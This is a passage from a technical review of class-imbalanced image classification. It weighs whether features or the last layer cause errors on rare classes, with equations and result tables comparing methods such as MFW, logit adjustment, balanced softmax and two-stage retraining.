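The factor that multiplies the minor image's features shrinks its feature gradient. In the worked case it falls from 0.9 to 0.74, while the factor for the major image falls from 0.69 to 0.24. Ye and colleagues count this as a second benefit, because it keeps the classifier from settling on the major classes too quickly. Because this also affects the classifier, a rise in accuracy cannot be credited to better features alone. The lower feature deviation is more specific evidence of better features, since it does not depend directly on the last layer.

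MFW does not make minor-class gradients smaller throughout training. Ye and colleagues note that it leaves a higher training loss in the final epochs, because it holds images closer to the decision boundary, and that gradients are then slightly larger than under plain training. Deviation is still lower at that point, so if gradients cause deviation, they must do so earlier, while the network is still correcting its mistakes on minor-class images.

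### Tuning and training time

Some of MFW's gain may come from longer training. On CIFAR, Ye and colleagues trained MFW for 300 epochs but plain training and the other baselines for 200, explaining that the baselines had converged by then and MFW sometimes had not. In the four-class experiment, MFW and plain training both ran for 200 epochs, and MFW was still 5.35 points ahead. On iNaturalist, where both also ran for the same number of epochs, the gain fell from 6.7 points after 90 epochs to 3.0 after 180, because plain training improved more with the extra time.

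Ye and colleagues chose $\alpha$, the parameter of the beta distribution, using three held-out images per class, or 30 images for CIFAR-10. A set that small can hardly distinguish values of $\alpha$ whose scores differ by a few points. In all four ratio-100 settings, however, the published score equals the best test score among the five values of $\alpha$ that they report, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high. On the CIFAR-10 step set, the scores ranged from 73.3% to 80.1%. Even the worst value beat plain training by about 8 points, so the method helps without careful tuning, though tuning affects how much.

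The baseline is also weak by later standards. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) matched the best specialised methods by tuning only ordinary parts of training, such as the batch size, data augmentation and optimiser. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, the 500-epoch recipe from the feature-deviation paper brings plain training to 79.1%, slightly above MFW's 78.5%. Stronger augmentation also helps MFW, raising its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ratio 200 to 47.8%, from at most 43.0% in the main results. Neither the paper nor its supplement compares plain training and MFW under the same strong recipe on CIFAR.

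### A measurement that points the other way

In *Influence-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Visual Classification* (2021), Park, Lim and colleagues reported that majority-class images have larger gradients than minority-class images. They trained a ResNet-32 on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at ratio 100 for 200 epochs, then measured each image's "influence", the size of its gradient on the last layer's weights. This equals the image's total error over all classes multiplied by the size of its features. Images of the largest class had much greater influence than images of the smallest, but the two classes differed little in a network trained on the full, balanced dataset.

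The two findings are compatible. Park and colleagues compared the 50 most influential images of each class. These are all the images in the smallest class but only the top 1% in the largest, so a few hard images from major classes are enough to produce the gap. They also measured once, after training, when the network had fitted nearly all the minor-class images and its errors on them were small. Ye and colleagues averaged over whole classes and tracked the averages through training.

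The remedies are harder to reconcile. Park and colleagues blame major-class images that lie among the minor-class ones and distort the decision boundary around themselves. For the second half of training, they divide each image's loss by its influence, which reduces the effect of the images with the largest gradients, and multiply it by a weight that is larger for smaller classes. They included the class weight partly because they expect minor-class images to have a large influence too, since there are so few of them. This method reached 78.3% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 76.5% on the step set. It does as well as MFW on the long-tailed set despite being based on a different diagnosis, so a high score there is weak support for either diagnosis. The step set distinguishes the methods better, with MFW 3.6 points ahead.

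### Later support and an admitted gap

Mustapha and colleagues also concluded, from tabular data, that networks first under-fit the smaller class and then over-fit it. Their networks eventually fitted the training examples almost perfectly but recognised fewer new examples of the smaller class, and the gap narrowed as the imbalance ratio fell. On the network intrusion records, the networks learned both classes equally fast and also did well on new examples of both. That fits the account, although classes this well separated would be easy to recognise whatever the order of learning. Mustapha and colleagues did not intervene on the early phase and then measure the features.

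Balanced batches intervene on early under-fitting, but the results are less favourable to this view. Balanced batches removed the early drop in Francazi and colleagues' networks but hardly improved Ye and colleagues' ResNet-32, which should have improved more if early under-fitting were the main cause of over-fitting. This may be because balanced batches also encourage the network to memorise the few minor images, whereas MFW slows learning of the major classes without repeating images.

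*Class-imbalanced Learning*, a set of lecture slides that presents MFW as the lecturers' own method, describes the same chain from under-fitting to deviation. The slides end with the caveat that the minor classes still have too little training data for a model to generalise well from them. But MFW lowers the deviation of the smallest class without adding images of the minor classes, so the number of images cannot be the only thing that determines how far the features shift.

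## The view that the last layer is biased against minor classes

The feature-deviation and large-gradient accounts both place the failure in the features. Other researchers argue that it lies in the last layer, where skewed training data leaves the minor-class weight vectors badly placed, so the network mislabels images even when their features are good.

In this account, "gradient imbalance" means that the weight vector for a single minor class receives a much smaller gradient from that class's own images than from all other images.

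### Pull and push on a weight vector

At each training step, a class's own images pull its weight vector towards their features, and all other images push it away from theirs. The strength of each pull or push is the network's error on that class for that image.

The table is for long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, with a network that starts by giving every class a probability of 0.1. Each image of a class then pulls that class's weight vector toward its feature with strength 0.9, and each image of any other class pushes the vector away with strength 0.1. The table adds up these strengths as if all features were alike.

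| Class | Images | Pull | Push | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 741 | +3,759 |
| 3 | 1,796 | 1,616 | 1,061 | +555 |
| 4 | 1,077 | 969 | 1,133 | −164 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 | 1,236 | −1,191 |

The net strength equals the class size minus the average class size, which is 1,241. At the first step it is therefore positive for the three largest classes and negative for the other seven. For class 10, which has 50 images, it is only 4% less negative than it would be for a class with no images.

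Yang and colleagues attribute the convergence of minor-class weight vectors to the same images pushing on them. Here, about 99% of the images that push on class 10 also push on class 9.

The table describes only the start of training, because pull and push even out once the network has learned the class frequencies. By then, however, the logit of class 10 must be 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) below that of class 1 on a typical image, and this gap is the bias.

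Classes can also contribute unequally to the push even when the totals are equal. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, measured the push of each class on the weight vector of the smallest class in long-tailed CIFAR-10. From epoch 40 onwards, the contributions still differed greatly in size. They argue that the major classes largely determine the direction of a minor-class weight vector, which points away from major-class features.

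### Rebalancing pull and push

If too little pull is the problem, training could strengthen the pull and weaken the push. *Equalization Loss v2* (Tan, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does this for object detection, where a network proposes many regions of a picture and classifies each one. The detector has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class, and almost every region is a "no" example for a rare class.

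The correction for each class depends on $g$, its running ratio of accumulated pull to accumulated push. The method multiplies each new pull gradient by $q$ and each new push gradient by $r$:

$$r = f(g), \qquad q = 1 + 4\,(1-f(g)), \qquad f(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-12(g-0.8)}}$$

For a class whose ratio of positive to negative gradients is near 0, the reweighting makes the positive gradients five times as strong and almost removes the negative ones. At a ratio of 1, the factors are 1.33 and 0.92. The running ratio is computed from the adjusted gradients, so the correction fades as the class approaches balance.

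The experiments used LVIS, a detection dataset with 1,203 categories, where a rare category appears in at most ten training images. The plain detector scored zero on rare categories in average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. Adding a branch that judges whether a region contains any object raised the score to 1.9. Weakening the gradients that push a category's score down raised it to 7.3, and also strengthening those that pull it up raised it to 14.9. Frequent categories gained slightly, from 27.4 to 28.6. Training the plain detector three times as long raised rare categories only to 2.0, so slow learning alone does not explain the failure.

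This is good evidence for detection, but image classification differs in two ways. It has no background regions to multiply the "no" examples, and softmax makes the classes compete for each image. In their 2022 paper, Tan and colleagues tried the yes-or-no version on ImageNet-LT, and accuracy on classes with 20 images or fewer reached only 11.4%, compared with 5.9% for plain training. They therefore designed a softmax version for classification:

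$$p_c = \frac{G_c^{\,\pi}\, e^{z_c}}{\sum_j G_j^{\,\pi}\, e^{z_j}}$$

Here $G_c$ is the accumulated pull of class $c$, and $\pi$ controls the strength of the correction. Tan and colleagues use the accumulated pull as a proxy for class frequency because it grows with class size. In classification, their gradient method therefore corrects for class frequencies.

### Shifting logits by class frequency

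In the simplest version of the last-layer view, a network trained on skewed data learns the class frequencies of that data, which are wrong for a balanced test set. This explanation does not involve gradients.

Let $\pi_c$ now be the share of training images in class $c$, and let $p(x \mid c)$ be the probability of seeing image $x$ given that class. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class $c$ for a training image is

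$$p_{\text{train}}(c \mid x) = \frac{\pi_c\, p(x \mid c)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)}$$

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax output equals this probability. Taking logarithms gives

$$z_c = \log p(x \mid c) + \log \pi_c + \text{a term that is the same for all classes}$$

On a balanced test set, every class is equally likely before the network sees the image, so the best guess is the class with the highest $p(x \mid c)$. Subtracting $\log \pi_c$ from each logit leaves exactly that ranking:

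$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\,(z_c - \log \pi_c)$$

This correction is called logit adjustment. Suppose a network trained on long-tailed CIFAR-10 gives an image a probability of 90% for the largest class and 10% for the smallest. Dividing each probability by its class size, 5,000 or 50, and rescaling gives 8% and 92%, so the prediction changes to the smallest class.

The shift can also go into the training loss, by adding $\log \pi_c$ to each logit before the softmax:

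$$\ell = -\log \frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{z_c}}$$

The network then predicts with its unshifted logits. Balanced softmax has this form, and it also removes the imbalance in the earlier table. If all logits start equal, the loss already gives class 10 a probability of 0.4%, so its pull and push are both 49.8 at the first step. The network no longer has to learn the class frequencies by moving the minor-class weight vectors away from everything else.

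Xie and colleagues set out to balance pull and push and arrived at the same loss, written with $n_c/n_y$ in the denominator. With a ResNet-32 at ratio 100, they reached 83.3% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 47.2% on long-tailed CIFAR-100, compared with the plain results of 70.4% and 38.4% that they quote from earlier work. Their training recipe does not seem to account for the gain, because their plain network reached 92.8% on the full CIFAR-10, about the same as other plain ResNet-32s.

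The CIFAR experiments used class sizes counted within each batch. When a batch has no images of a class, the class drops out of the denominator and its weight vector receives no gradient. With a batch size of 128, the smallest CIFAR-10 class is missing from about 60% of batches.

Tan and colleagues compared these corrections under common settings on two larger datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT. For Places-LT, they started from a larger network pretrained on the full ImageNet and retrained only its last layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Many" means classes with at least 100 training images, and "few" means classes with 20 or fewer.

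| Method | ImageNet-LT, all | Many | Few | Places-LT, all | Many | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 41.8 | 64.4 | 5.9 | 31.5 | 46.6 | 11.0 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 47.6 | 59.2 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 30.6 |
| Logit adjustment during training | 47.3 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 39.7 | 42.6 | 33.0 |
| Balanced softmax | 47.6 | 59.4 | 22.8 | 39.6 | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Softmax equalization loss | 51.3 | 58.9 | 39.2 | 40.8 | 39.1 | 42.6 |

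Logit adjustment after training is the most informative row because it shifts the logits without changing the features or the weights. On ImageNet-LT it nearly quadrupled accuracy on the rare classes, so the plain network's features must have held information that its biased logits did not reflect. But the rare classes were still 36 points behind the common ones, and building the shift into training did no better. On Places-LT, where most of the features came from another dataset, the same shift left a gap of only 12 points. We would expect this pattern if the last layer causes most of the harm when the features are sound, and the features cause much of it when the network learns them from imbalanced data.

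The equalization loss did even better on ImageNet-LT and barely lowered accuracy on the common classes. A larger shift of the same kind would have lowered their accuracy, so the accumulated gradients probably reflect something that class size doesn't, such as how hard a class is to learn. On Places-LT, accuracy on the common classes was 3.5 points lower than with logit adjustment during training, and the overall gain was only 1.1 points.

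The derivation assumes that the softmax output equals the true probabilities, which is doubtful for a network that has memorised its training images. Such a network gives the correct class a probability near 1 on every training image, even ambiguous ones. On new images, the correct logit of a minor class then drops by an amount that depends on its features. If the drop is larger than the shift, the image remains misclassified.

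### When minor-class weight vectors merge

A constant shift to the logits cannot help distinguish two minor classes that have the same weight vector, because their logits are equal on every image. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) predicted that this happens when the imbalance is strong enough, and called it minority collapse.

Their model keeps the last layer and replaces the rest of the network with free variables, so each training image's features can take any values, subject only to caps on the average squared length of the features and of the weight vectors. With balanced classes, the best solution is the pattern known as neural collapse. The features of each class shrink to a single point in the direction of the class's weight vector, and the weight vectors have equal lengths and spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes,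 every pair of weight vectors is about 96 degrees apart.

When some classes are major and others minor, the major classes supply most of the loss. The solution uses its limited vector length to separate the major classes, and the minor-class vectors draw closer together as the imbalance ratio rises. Beyond a threshold they merge, and the network gives all minor classes the same probability for any image. Fang and colleagues proved that the vectors merge as the ratio tends to infinity. The finite threshold comes from solving the model numerically.

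They then looked for merging in VGG and ResNet networks trained for 350 epochs on step-imbalanced CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The angles between minor-class weight vectors did fall to zero at high imbalance ratios. For a ResNet-18 with seven major classes, this took a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one image per minor class, and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two.

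Fang and colleagues also kept the minor classes at five or six images each while increasing the major classes to 1,000 times that size. Accuracy on the minor classes fell, sometimes below 10%. Repeating the minor images during training helped. For a VGG network with five major classes on FashionMNIST, it raised minor-class accuracy from 20.3% to 57.2%. But repeating them 1,000 times, enough to equalise the class sizes, never gave the best result.

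Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, replied that merging depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. They pointed out that in Fang and colleagues' experiments, merging required a ratio above 1,000 at a weight decay of 0.0005, and happened near 100 only when the penalty was ten times stronger. They also proved, in a closely related model, that for any given ratio a small enough penalty prevents merging.

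A network whose minor-class vectors have merged cannot tell those classes apart, so it also cannot fit all of their training images. Ye and colleagues' ResNet-32 fitted nearly all of its minor-class training images at imbalance ratios up to 200, so its minor-class vectors had not merged. Minority collapse therefore cannot explain the errors on the usual CIFAR benchmarks.

### Longer weight vectors for major classes

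Thrampoulidis and colleagues also worked out what the last layer looks like when nothing merges. They took the limit of vanishing weight decay, with features again free. For $C$ classes, half of them major, and an imbalance ratio $\rho$, their results can be written as

$$\frac{\|w_{\text{major}}\|^2}{\|w_{\text{minor}}\|^2} = \frac{(C-2)\sqrt{\rho} + q}{(C-2) + q}, \qquad \cos(w_{\text{minor}}, w'_{\text{minor}}) = \frac{q-2}{C-2+q}, \qquad q = \sqrt{\frac{\rho+1}{2}}$$

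With ten classes and an imbalance ratio of 100, the major-class weight vectors are 2.4 times as long as the minor-class ones. The angle between two minor-class vectors is 96 degrees when the classes are balanced, 70 degrees at a ratio of 100, and 48 degrees at a ratio of 1,000. In trained networks, the ratio of the lengths was close to the predicted value.

In this solution, the correct logit exceeds the wrong ones by the same margin for every training image, even though the major classes have longer weight vectors. The features of minor-class images compensate by being nearly three times as long as those of major-class images. This matches Ye and colleagues' finding that the correct logit was about equally high for all classes in training. If new minor-class images have shorter features than those seen in training, as Li and colleagues suspected, the features no longer compensate and the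 longer weight vectors favour the major classes.

Test error on minor classes depends on the images. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 without flips or crops on three step-imbalanced datasets, each with an imbalance ratio of 100 and 50 images per minor class. The network fitted every minor-class training image in all three, but its error on minor-class test images was 6% for MNIST digits, 29% for FashionMNIST and 98% for CIFAR-10. The theory predicts the same arrangement of weight vectors for all three datasets, although real networks matched it less closely at this ratio than at lower ones. Because that arrangement depends only on class sizes, it cannot explain why the error differs so much between datasets.

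### Whether neural collapse is the right target

If imbalance distorts the last layer's weight vectors, one remedy is to leave them untrained. Yang and colleagues fixed the vectors in the evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse and trained only the feature extractor, which removes the need to balance the pull and push on the vectors. They proved that in the free-feature model, the training features of every class line up with that class's weight vector at any imbalance ratio, and they reported clear gains on several imbalanced datasets.

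Wang, Gao and Xie (2026), in *Space Alignment Matters*, argue that methods of this kind still leave the features and the weight vectors pointing in different directions. They analysed a case where the class averages and the weight vectors both have the ideal arrangement, but one is rotated by an angle $\alpha$ from the other. When features scatter around their class average with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the error rate falls roughly as $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, and the rotation cuts $\beta$ to at most $\cos^2\alpha$ times its best value. A rotation of 30 degrees lowers $\beta$ by at least a quarter, and one of 60 degrees lowers it by at least three quarters.

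To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 with an added penalty on the angle. Accuracy rose with the penalty and fell when they reversed it to increase the angle. But they also measured similar angles for large, medium and small classes, so misalignment seems to hurt every class rather than explain why the rare ones do worse. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' solution instead implies unequal angles for step imbalance at ratio 100, about 6 degrees for major classes and 36 for minor ones.

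Hwang and colleagues dispute the target itself. They argue that shrinking the features of a rare class to a single point hurts its accuracy on new images. In their model, a class's average lies at a distance $\gamma$ from the nearest boundary, and its training features have a spread $s$ around that average. The error rate on test images is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\gamma - a s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \phi(s)/n}}\right)$$

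where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $n$ is the number of training images. Spread has a cost, because it reduces the distance to the boundary at a rate $a$. It also has a benefit, because $\phi(s)/n$, the uncertainty that comes from having few images, shrinks as the spread grows. Some spread is better than none whenever $n$ is below

$$n^* = \frac{-\gamma\,\phi'(0) - 2a\,\phi(0)}{2a\sigma^2}$$

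For example, when $\gamma = a = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $\phi(s) = e^{-5s}$, the threshold is about 37 images. For a class with five images, the error rate is 2.1% at zero spread and 0.8% at a spread of 0.3. A class with 500 images has its lowest error rate at zero spread.

The result depends on the assumption that uncertainty shrinks as features spread out. Hwang and colleagues take this from earlier work on transfer learning and do not derive it for networks trained on imbalanced data. Their experiments are consistent with it, since compressing the rare classes' features further made those classes generalise worse. Wang and colleagues' analysis leaves out the number of training images, so it cannot account for this effect. The two proposals can be combined, because a class's average feature can align with its weight vector while the individual features keep some spread.

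Hwang and colleagues use the fixed, evenly spread last layer, with larger margins for smaller classes, on all their datasets except iNaturalist, which has too many classes for that arrangement. They still apply logit adjustment after training, so fixing the weight vectors did not remove the need for the frequency correction in their system.

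## Whether the features or the last layer do more of the harm

Experimenters can test whether the features or the last layer do more of the harm by keeping one and replacing the other. If the last layer is at fault, fitting a new one on the same features should recover most of the accuracy lost on rare classes. If the features are at fault, a new last layer should recover little, because images of different classes already overlap in the features.

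### Swapping one part at a time

Ye and colleagues ran the swap with two training sets of 12,406 images each. One was long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 100, and the other was a balanced subset of CIFAR-10 with about 1,240 images per class. They trained a network on each set with plain training, froze its feature extractor, and replaced its last layer with one fitted on the other set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the swapped networks and the two unaltered ones.

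| | Last layer from balanced data | Last layer from imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Features from balanced data | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| Features from imbalanced data | 77.7 | 71.1 |

The fully imbalanced network is 14.5 points behind the fully balanced one. Replacing its last layer recovers 6.6 of those points (46%), and replacing its features recovers 11.1 (77%). These gains add up to more than the whole gap because they overlap. A last layer fitted on balanced data makes up for some of the damage in the features, and good features reduce the harm done by an imbalanced last layer. Averaged over the two possible orders of replacement, the features account for 9.5 points and the last layer for 5.0, or about two-thirds and one-third.

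The last-layer repair had more help in this experiment than it would have in practice. At least 1,190 of the balanced set's images of the smallest class were not used to train the imbalanced feature extractor, so the new last layer could adapt to the features the extractor produces for unseen images. The repair still ended 7.9 points short.

The balanced extractor trained on about 25 times as many images of the smallest class, so its better features may come from the extra rare images rather than the even class sizes.

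Uneven class sizes explain only part of the accuracy that long-tailed training loses relative to training on the full dataset. Cui and colleagues' ResNet-32 reached 93.4% with all 50,000 images, about 8 points more than was reached with the balanced subset. Roughly 8 of the 22 points lost therefore come from having a quarter as many images in total.

### Classifying without a last layer

A nearest-centre classifier replaces the last layer. It averages the features of each class's training images and assigns a new image to the class whose average is closest. It has no weight vectors, so the major classes cannot benefit from having longer ones.

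Ye and colleagues applied this classifier to features learned by four training methods on the same long-tailed CIFAR-10 images. They then repeated this with the averages of the test images, which removes the shift between training and test averages. That version needs the test labels, so it serves only as an upper bound. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Learned last layer | Nearest training average | Nearest test average |
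|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Re-sampling | 71.2 | 72.3 | 75.8 |
| Re-weighting | 72.6 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Class-dependent temperatures (CDT) | 79.4 | 78.8 | 79.4 |

With plain features, replacing the learned last layer with a nearest-centre classifier raises accuracy by 5.9 points to 77.0%. The swapped last layer reached almost the same accuracy, 77.7%, although it was a very different replacement and used images that the nearest-centre classifier did not have. This suggests that the features limit accuracy.

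Using the test averages adds only another 2.5 points, which is the accuracy this classifier loses directly to feature deviation as Ye and colleagues measure it. The result is still 6 points below the fully balanced network. This comparison is rough because they give no nearest-centre score for balanced features, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from something class averages don't capture. For example, the features of a rare class's test images may be so spread out that they overlap with those of other classes.

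Re-sampled features do worse than plain ones with either set of averages, so balanced batches harmed the features even after the effects of the last layer and the shift in the averages are removed. CDT's features are no better than plain ones when classified by test averages (79.4% against 79.5%), so its 8-point gain seems to come from a better-placed last layer.

Replacing the last layer with a nearest-centre classifier helps more as the imbalance grows. After plain training on long-tailed CIFAR-10, it gains 1.0 point at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 7.6 points at 200. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, it loses 1.1 points at a ratio of 10 but gains 2.7 at 100 and 3.5 at 200. The CIFAR-100 gains are small compared with the roughly 31 points by which plain training at a ratio of 100 falls short of training on all the images.

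### Training the features and the last layer separately

The opposing reading goes back to Kang and colleagues, who in 2020 split training into two stages. They trained the whole network on ordinary random batches, then froze the features and retrained only the last layer on balanced batches. A cheaper variant skips the retraining and divides each weight vector by a power of its own length:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \; \frac{w_c^\top f_\theta(x)}{\|w_c\|^{\tau}}$$

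Setting $\tau = 0$ changes nothing, and $\tau = 1$ removes the differences in length completely.

The survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes Kang and colleagues' two-stage scheme as the pioneering one. It reports that ordinary random sampling gave the best features, and that readjusting the last layer alone improved accuracy significantly. Kang and colleagues concluded that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features.

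Their retrained networks reached 49.6% accuracy on ImageNet-LT and 36.7% on Places-LT, according to the published results that Terven and colleagues collected. On classes with few images, accuracy was 27.3% and 24.9%, respectively. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, plain training reached only 5.9% and 11.0% on such classes, though networks and training recipes differ between papers.

Ye and colleagues found smaller gains from rescaling the weight vectors on CIFAR at an imbalance ratio of 100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.1% on the long-tailed version and from 65.3% to 73.0% on the step version. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 40.1% to 43.6% on the long-tailed version and from 39.9% to 45.2% on the step version.

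Balanced batches help in the second stage, when only the last layer is retrained, but did little for whole networks, probably because a last layer alone cannot memorise its training images. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a theoretical study of how to weight the loss when retraining a last layer, draws the same distinction. When a model has far more dimensions than training examples and can separate them all, only discarding major-class examples and using a classifier that gives the classes different margins have raised minor-class accuracy. In last-layer retraining, which often involves about as many examples as parameters, the loss weights do matter, and the best ones can outperform the usual ratio of class frequencies.

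Kang and colleagues' findings are consistent with the swap experiment because the two involve different comparisons. Kang and colleagues compared ways of sampling the same long-tailed data, and plain sampling gave the best features. Features from plain sampling also did better than features from re-sampling in the nearest-centre results. In the swap experiment, features learned from long-tailed data were much worse than features learned from balanced data.

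Later summaries tend to blur this difference. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) says two-stage training shows that the feature extractor keeps enough capacity to extract rare-class information. That capacity is enough for a new last layer to improve on the original one, but on CIFAR-10 it is not enough to match balanced training.

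### Retraining the last layer after balanced softmax

Terven and colleagues (July 2026) asked how much rare-class accuracy the last layer still loses after the whole network is trained with balanced softmax, which already corrects for class frequencies. They trained each network this way for 200 epochs, then froze the features and trained only the last layer for another 40. Each second-stage batch had eight images from each of 16 classes, or from all ten on CIFAR-10. They also ran the older two-stage method, which starts from plain training.

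The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The CIFAR sets have an imbalance ratio of 100. "Few" means the group of classes with the fewest images. On CIFAR-100, these classes have 20 or fewer images each.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all | Few | CIFAR-100, all | Few | ImageNet-LT, all | Few | Places-LT, all | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.3 | 53.4 | 37.3 | 9.9 | 46.0 | 22.4 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
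| Plain, then retrained last layer | 74.4 | 62.2 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 49.4 | 32.5 | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 75.7 | 64.3 | 40.7 | 19.9 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 27.6 | 18.6 |
| Balanced softmax, then retrained last layer | 77.8 | 70.2 | 41.1 | 25.1 | 49.4 | 45.1 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

After training with balanced softmax, retraining only the last layer with the features fixed raised rare-class accuracy by about 6 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100, 7 on ImageNet-LT and 10 on Places-LT. The features therefore already contained the information needed for this gain. On CIFAR-100, the gain stayed close to 5 points at imbalance ratios of 50, 100 and 200. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, it averaged 14 points, but the gains in the three runs were 5, 16 and 21 points.

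These gains probably overstate what the features had to offer, because the second stage corrects for class size twice. Balanced batches alone would teach the last layer that all classes are equally common. Terven and colleagues also kept the balanced-softmax loss, which corrects again for each class's share of the training images, $\pi_c$. By the Bayes argument behind logit adjustment, a last layer that minimised this loss exactly would end with the logits

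$$z_c = \log p(x \mid c) - \log \pi_c + \text{a term that is the same for all classes}$$

On a balanced test set, the extra $-\log \pi_c$ is a bias towards rare classes. At an imbalance ratio of 100, it favours the smallest class over the largest by 4.6. Training an already fitted layer for forty epochs probably produces a much smaller bias, but the results are consistent with one. On Places-LT, accuracy on the common classes fell from 36.8% to 26.2%, 2 points below the rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy fell by 9 points on the common classes and by 1.6 points overall. Terven and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with other second-stage losses as a limitation.

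The older method corrects only once, so the table's second row gives a cleaner estimate. With plain features, retraining the last layer raised rare-class accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-10, 5 on CIFAR-100, 10 on ImageNet-LT and 7 on Places-LT. It raised overall accuracy by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets.

Even after both corrections, the rare classes trailed the common ones by 17 points on CIFAR-10, down from 36 with plain training, and by 32 points on CIFAR-100, down from 56.

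### Changing how the network learns its features

If the features matter, changing how the network learns them should change rare-class accuracy even when the last layer is fitted the same way. Lin and Yuan (2025), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, tested this with contrastive learning. This method trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image, or for images of the same class, and different features for other images. They froze the features from four contrastive methods and fitted a linear classifier to each set.

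On long-tailed CIFAR-10, rare classes trailed common ones by 44 to 53 percentage points with three earlier methods, and by 2 points with Lin and Yuan's method (69.4% against 67.6%). If Lin and Yuan fitted the classifier to long-tailed images, the last layer accounts for part of each gap. But that bias would affect all four methods, so the large differences between their gaps must come mainly from the features.

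Features can narrow the gap between common and rare classes and still be worse overall. The classifier on Lin and Yuan's features reached 68.2%, at least 3.5 points above the three rivals but below the 71% of plain training. It did far worse on common classes than an ordinary network. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (2026), pruning, which removes some of a network's connections, generally raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features and also narrowed the gap between the largest and smallest fifths of the classes.

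An older result, from *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), seems to favour the last-layer view, but it leaves out the main error, which is confusing rare images with common classes. The paper groups classes of similar size and uses one classifier for each group. When an oracle chose the classifier whose group contained the true class, accuracy on rare classes matched accuracy on common ones. The paper therefore attributes the usual drop to relative imbalance and not to a shortage of data. But the oracle also removes every common class from the choices for a rare image, so the result shows only that a model can tell rare classes from one another, which is easier.

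### How much depends on the dataset

The swap covers one dataset, one imbalance ratio and one small network, and the balance between features and last layer may differ elsewhere. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that plain training on ImageNet-LT misclassified a larger share of the rare classes' training images than of the common classes'. Accuracy on the rare classes was just under half as high on new images as on training images. On CIFAR, by contrast, the network fits nearly every training image. A new last layer can correct more errors where rare classes are partly under-fitted, which may be one reason retraining helped the rare classes most on ImageNet-LT.

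Zhu and colleagues also varied the strength of the frequency correction on Places-LT by multiplying the logarithm of class size by a factor $\beta$ during training, where $\beta = 1$ gives balanced softmax. Raising $\beta$ from 1.1 to 1.6 increased test accuracy on the rare classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and lowered it on the common classes from 35.5% to 31.2%. Overall accuracy stayed between 29.6% and 30.7%. At the best setting, 1.3, the network correctly classified 82 to 86% of the training images in every group, but only 35% of new images from common classes and 25% from rare ones. The correction mainly changed which classes did badly, and most of the errors on new images remained.

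On CIFAR-10, repairs that leave plainly trained features unchanged reach 74% to 78% accuracy, whether they use balanced batches, rescaled weight vectors, class averages or extra balanced data. Features learned from a balanced set of the same size allow 85.6%. The last layer therefore causes some of the error and is easier to fix, but the features account for more of the lost accuracy. The 78% limit applies only to features from plain training. Xie and colleagues reached 83.3% on the same long-tailed images by correcting for class frequencies from the start of training, which changes the features as well as the last layer.

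## Whether learning minor classes late does lasting harm or only takes longer

A network learns worse features from long-tailed images than from balanced ones, and it also fits the minor classes last. Researchers disagree about whether this delay causes the worse features. Ye and colleagues argue that the delay does lasting harm, because a network that corrects its minor-class errors late over-fits the few images it is correcting. Others think the delay mainly makes training longer, and expect a network that trains for long enough to learn both major and minor classes well. The delay comes from gradient imbalance, which in this section means a difference between the classes' total gradients. Early in training, the major classes have the larger total.

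### Two solutions a short distance apart

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) make the case for a cost in time in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They split the training loss into two parts,

$$L(\theta) = L_1(\theta) + L_0(\theta)$$

where $L_1$ adds up the losses of the majority's examples and $L_0$ those of the minority's, each divided by the total number of examples. They then compare two solutions. At $\hat\theta_1$ the gradient of $L_1$ is zero, so this solution ignores the minority. At $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the whole loss is zero, so it takes every example into account. Under certain assumptions, the solutions come in pairs that satisfy

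$$\|\hat\theta - \hat\theta_1\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

Here $\tau$ is an upper bound on the gradient and curvature of the minority part, and $\delta$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the majority part near its solutions.

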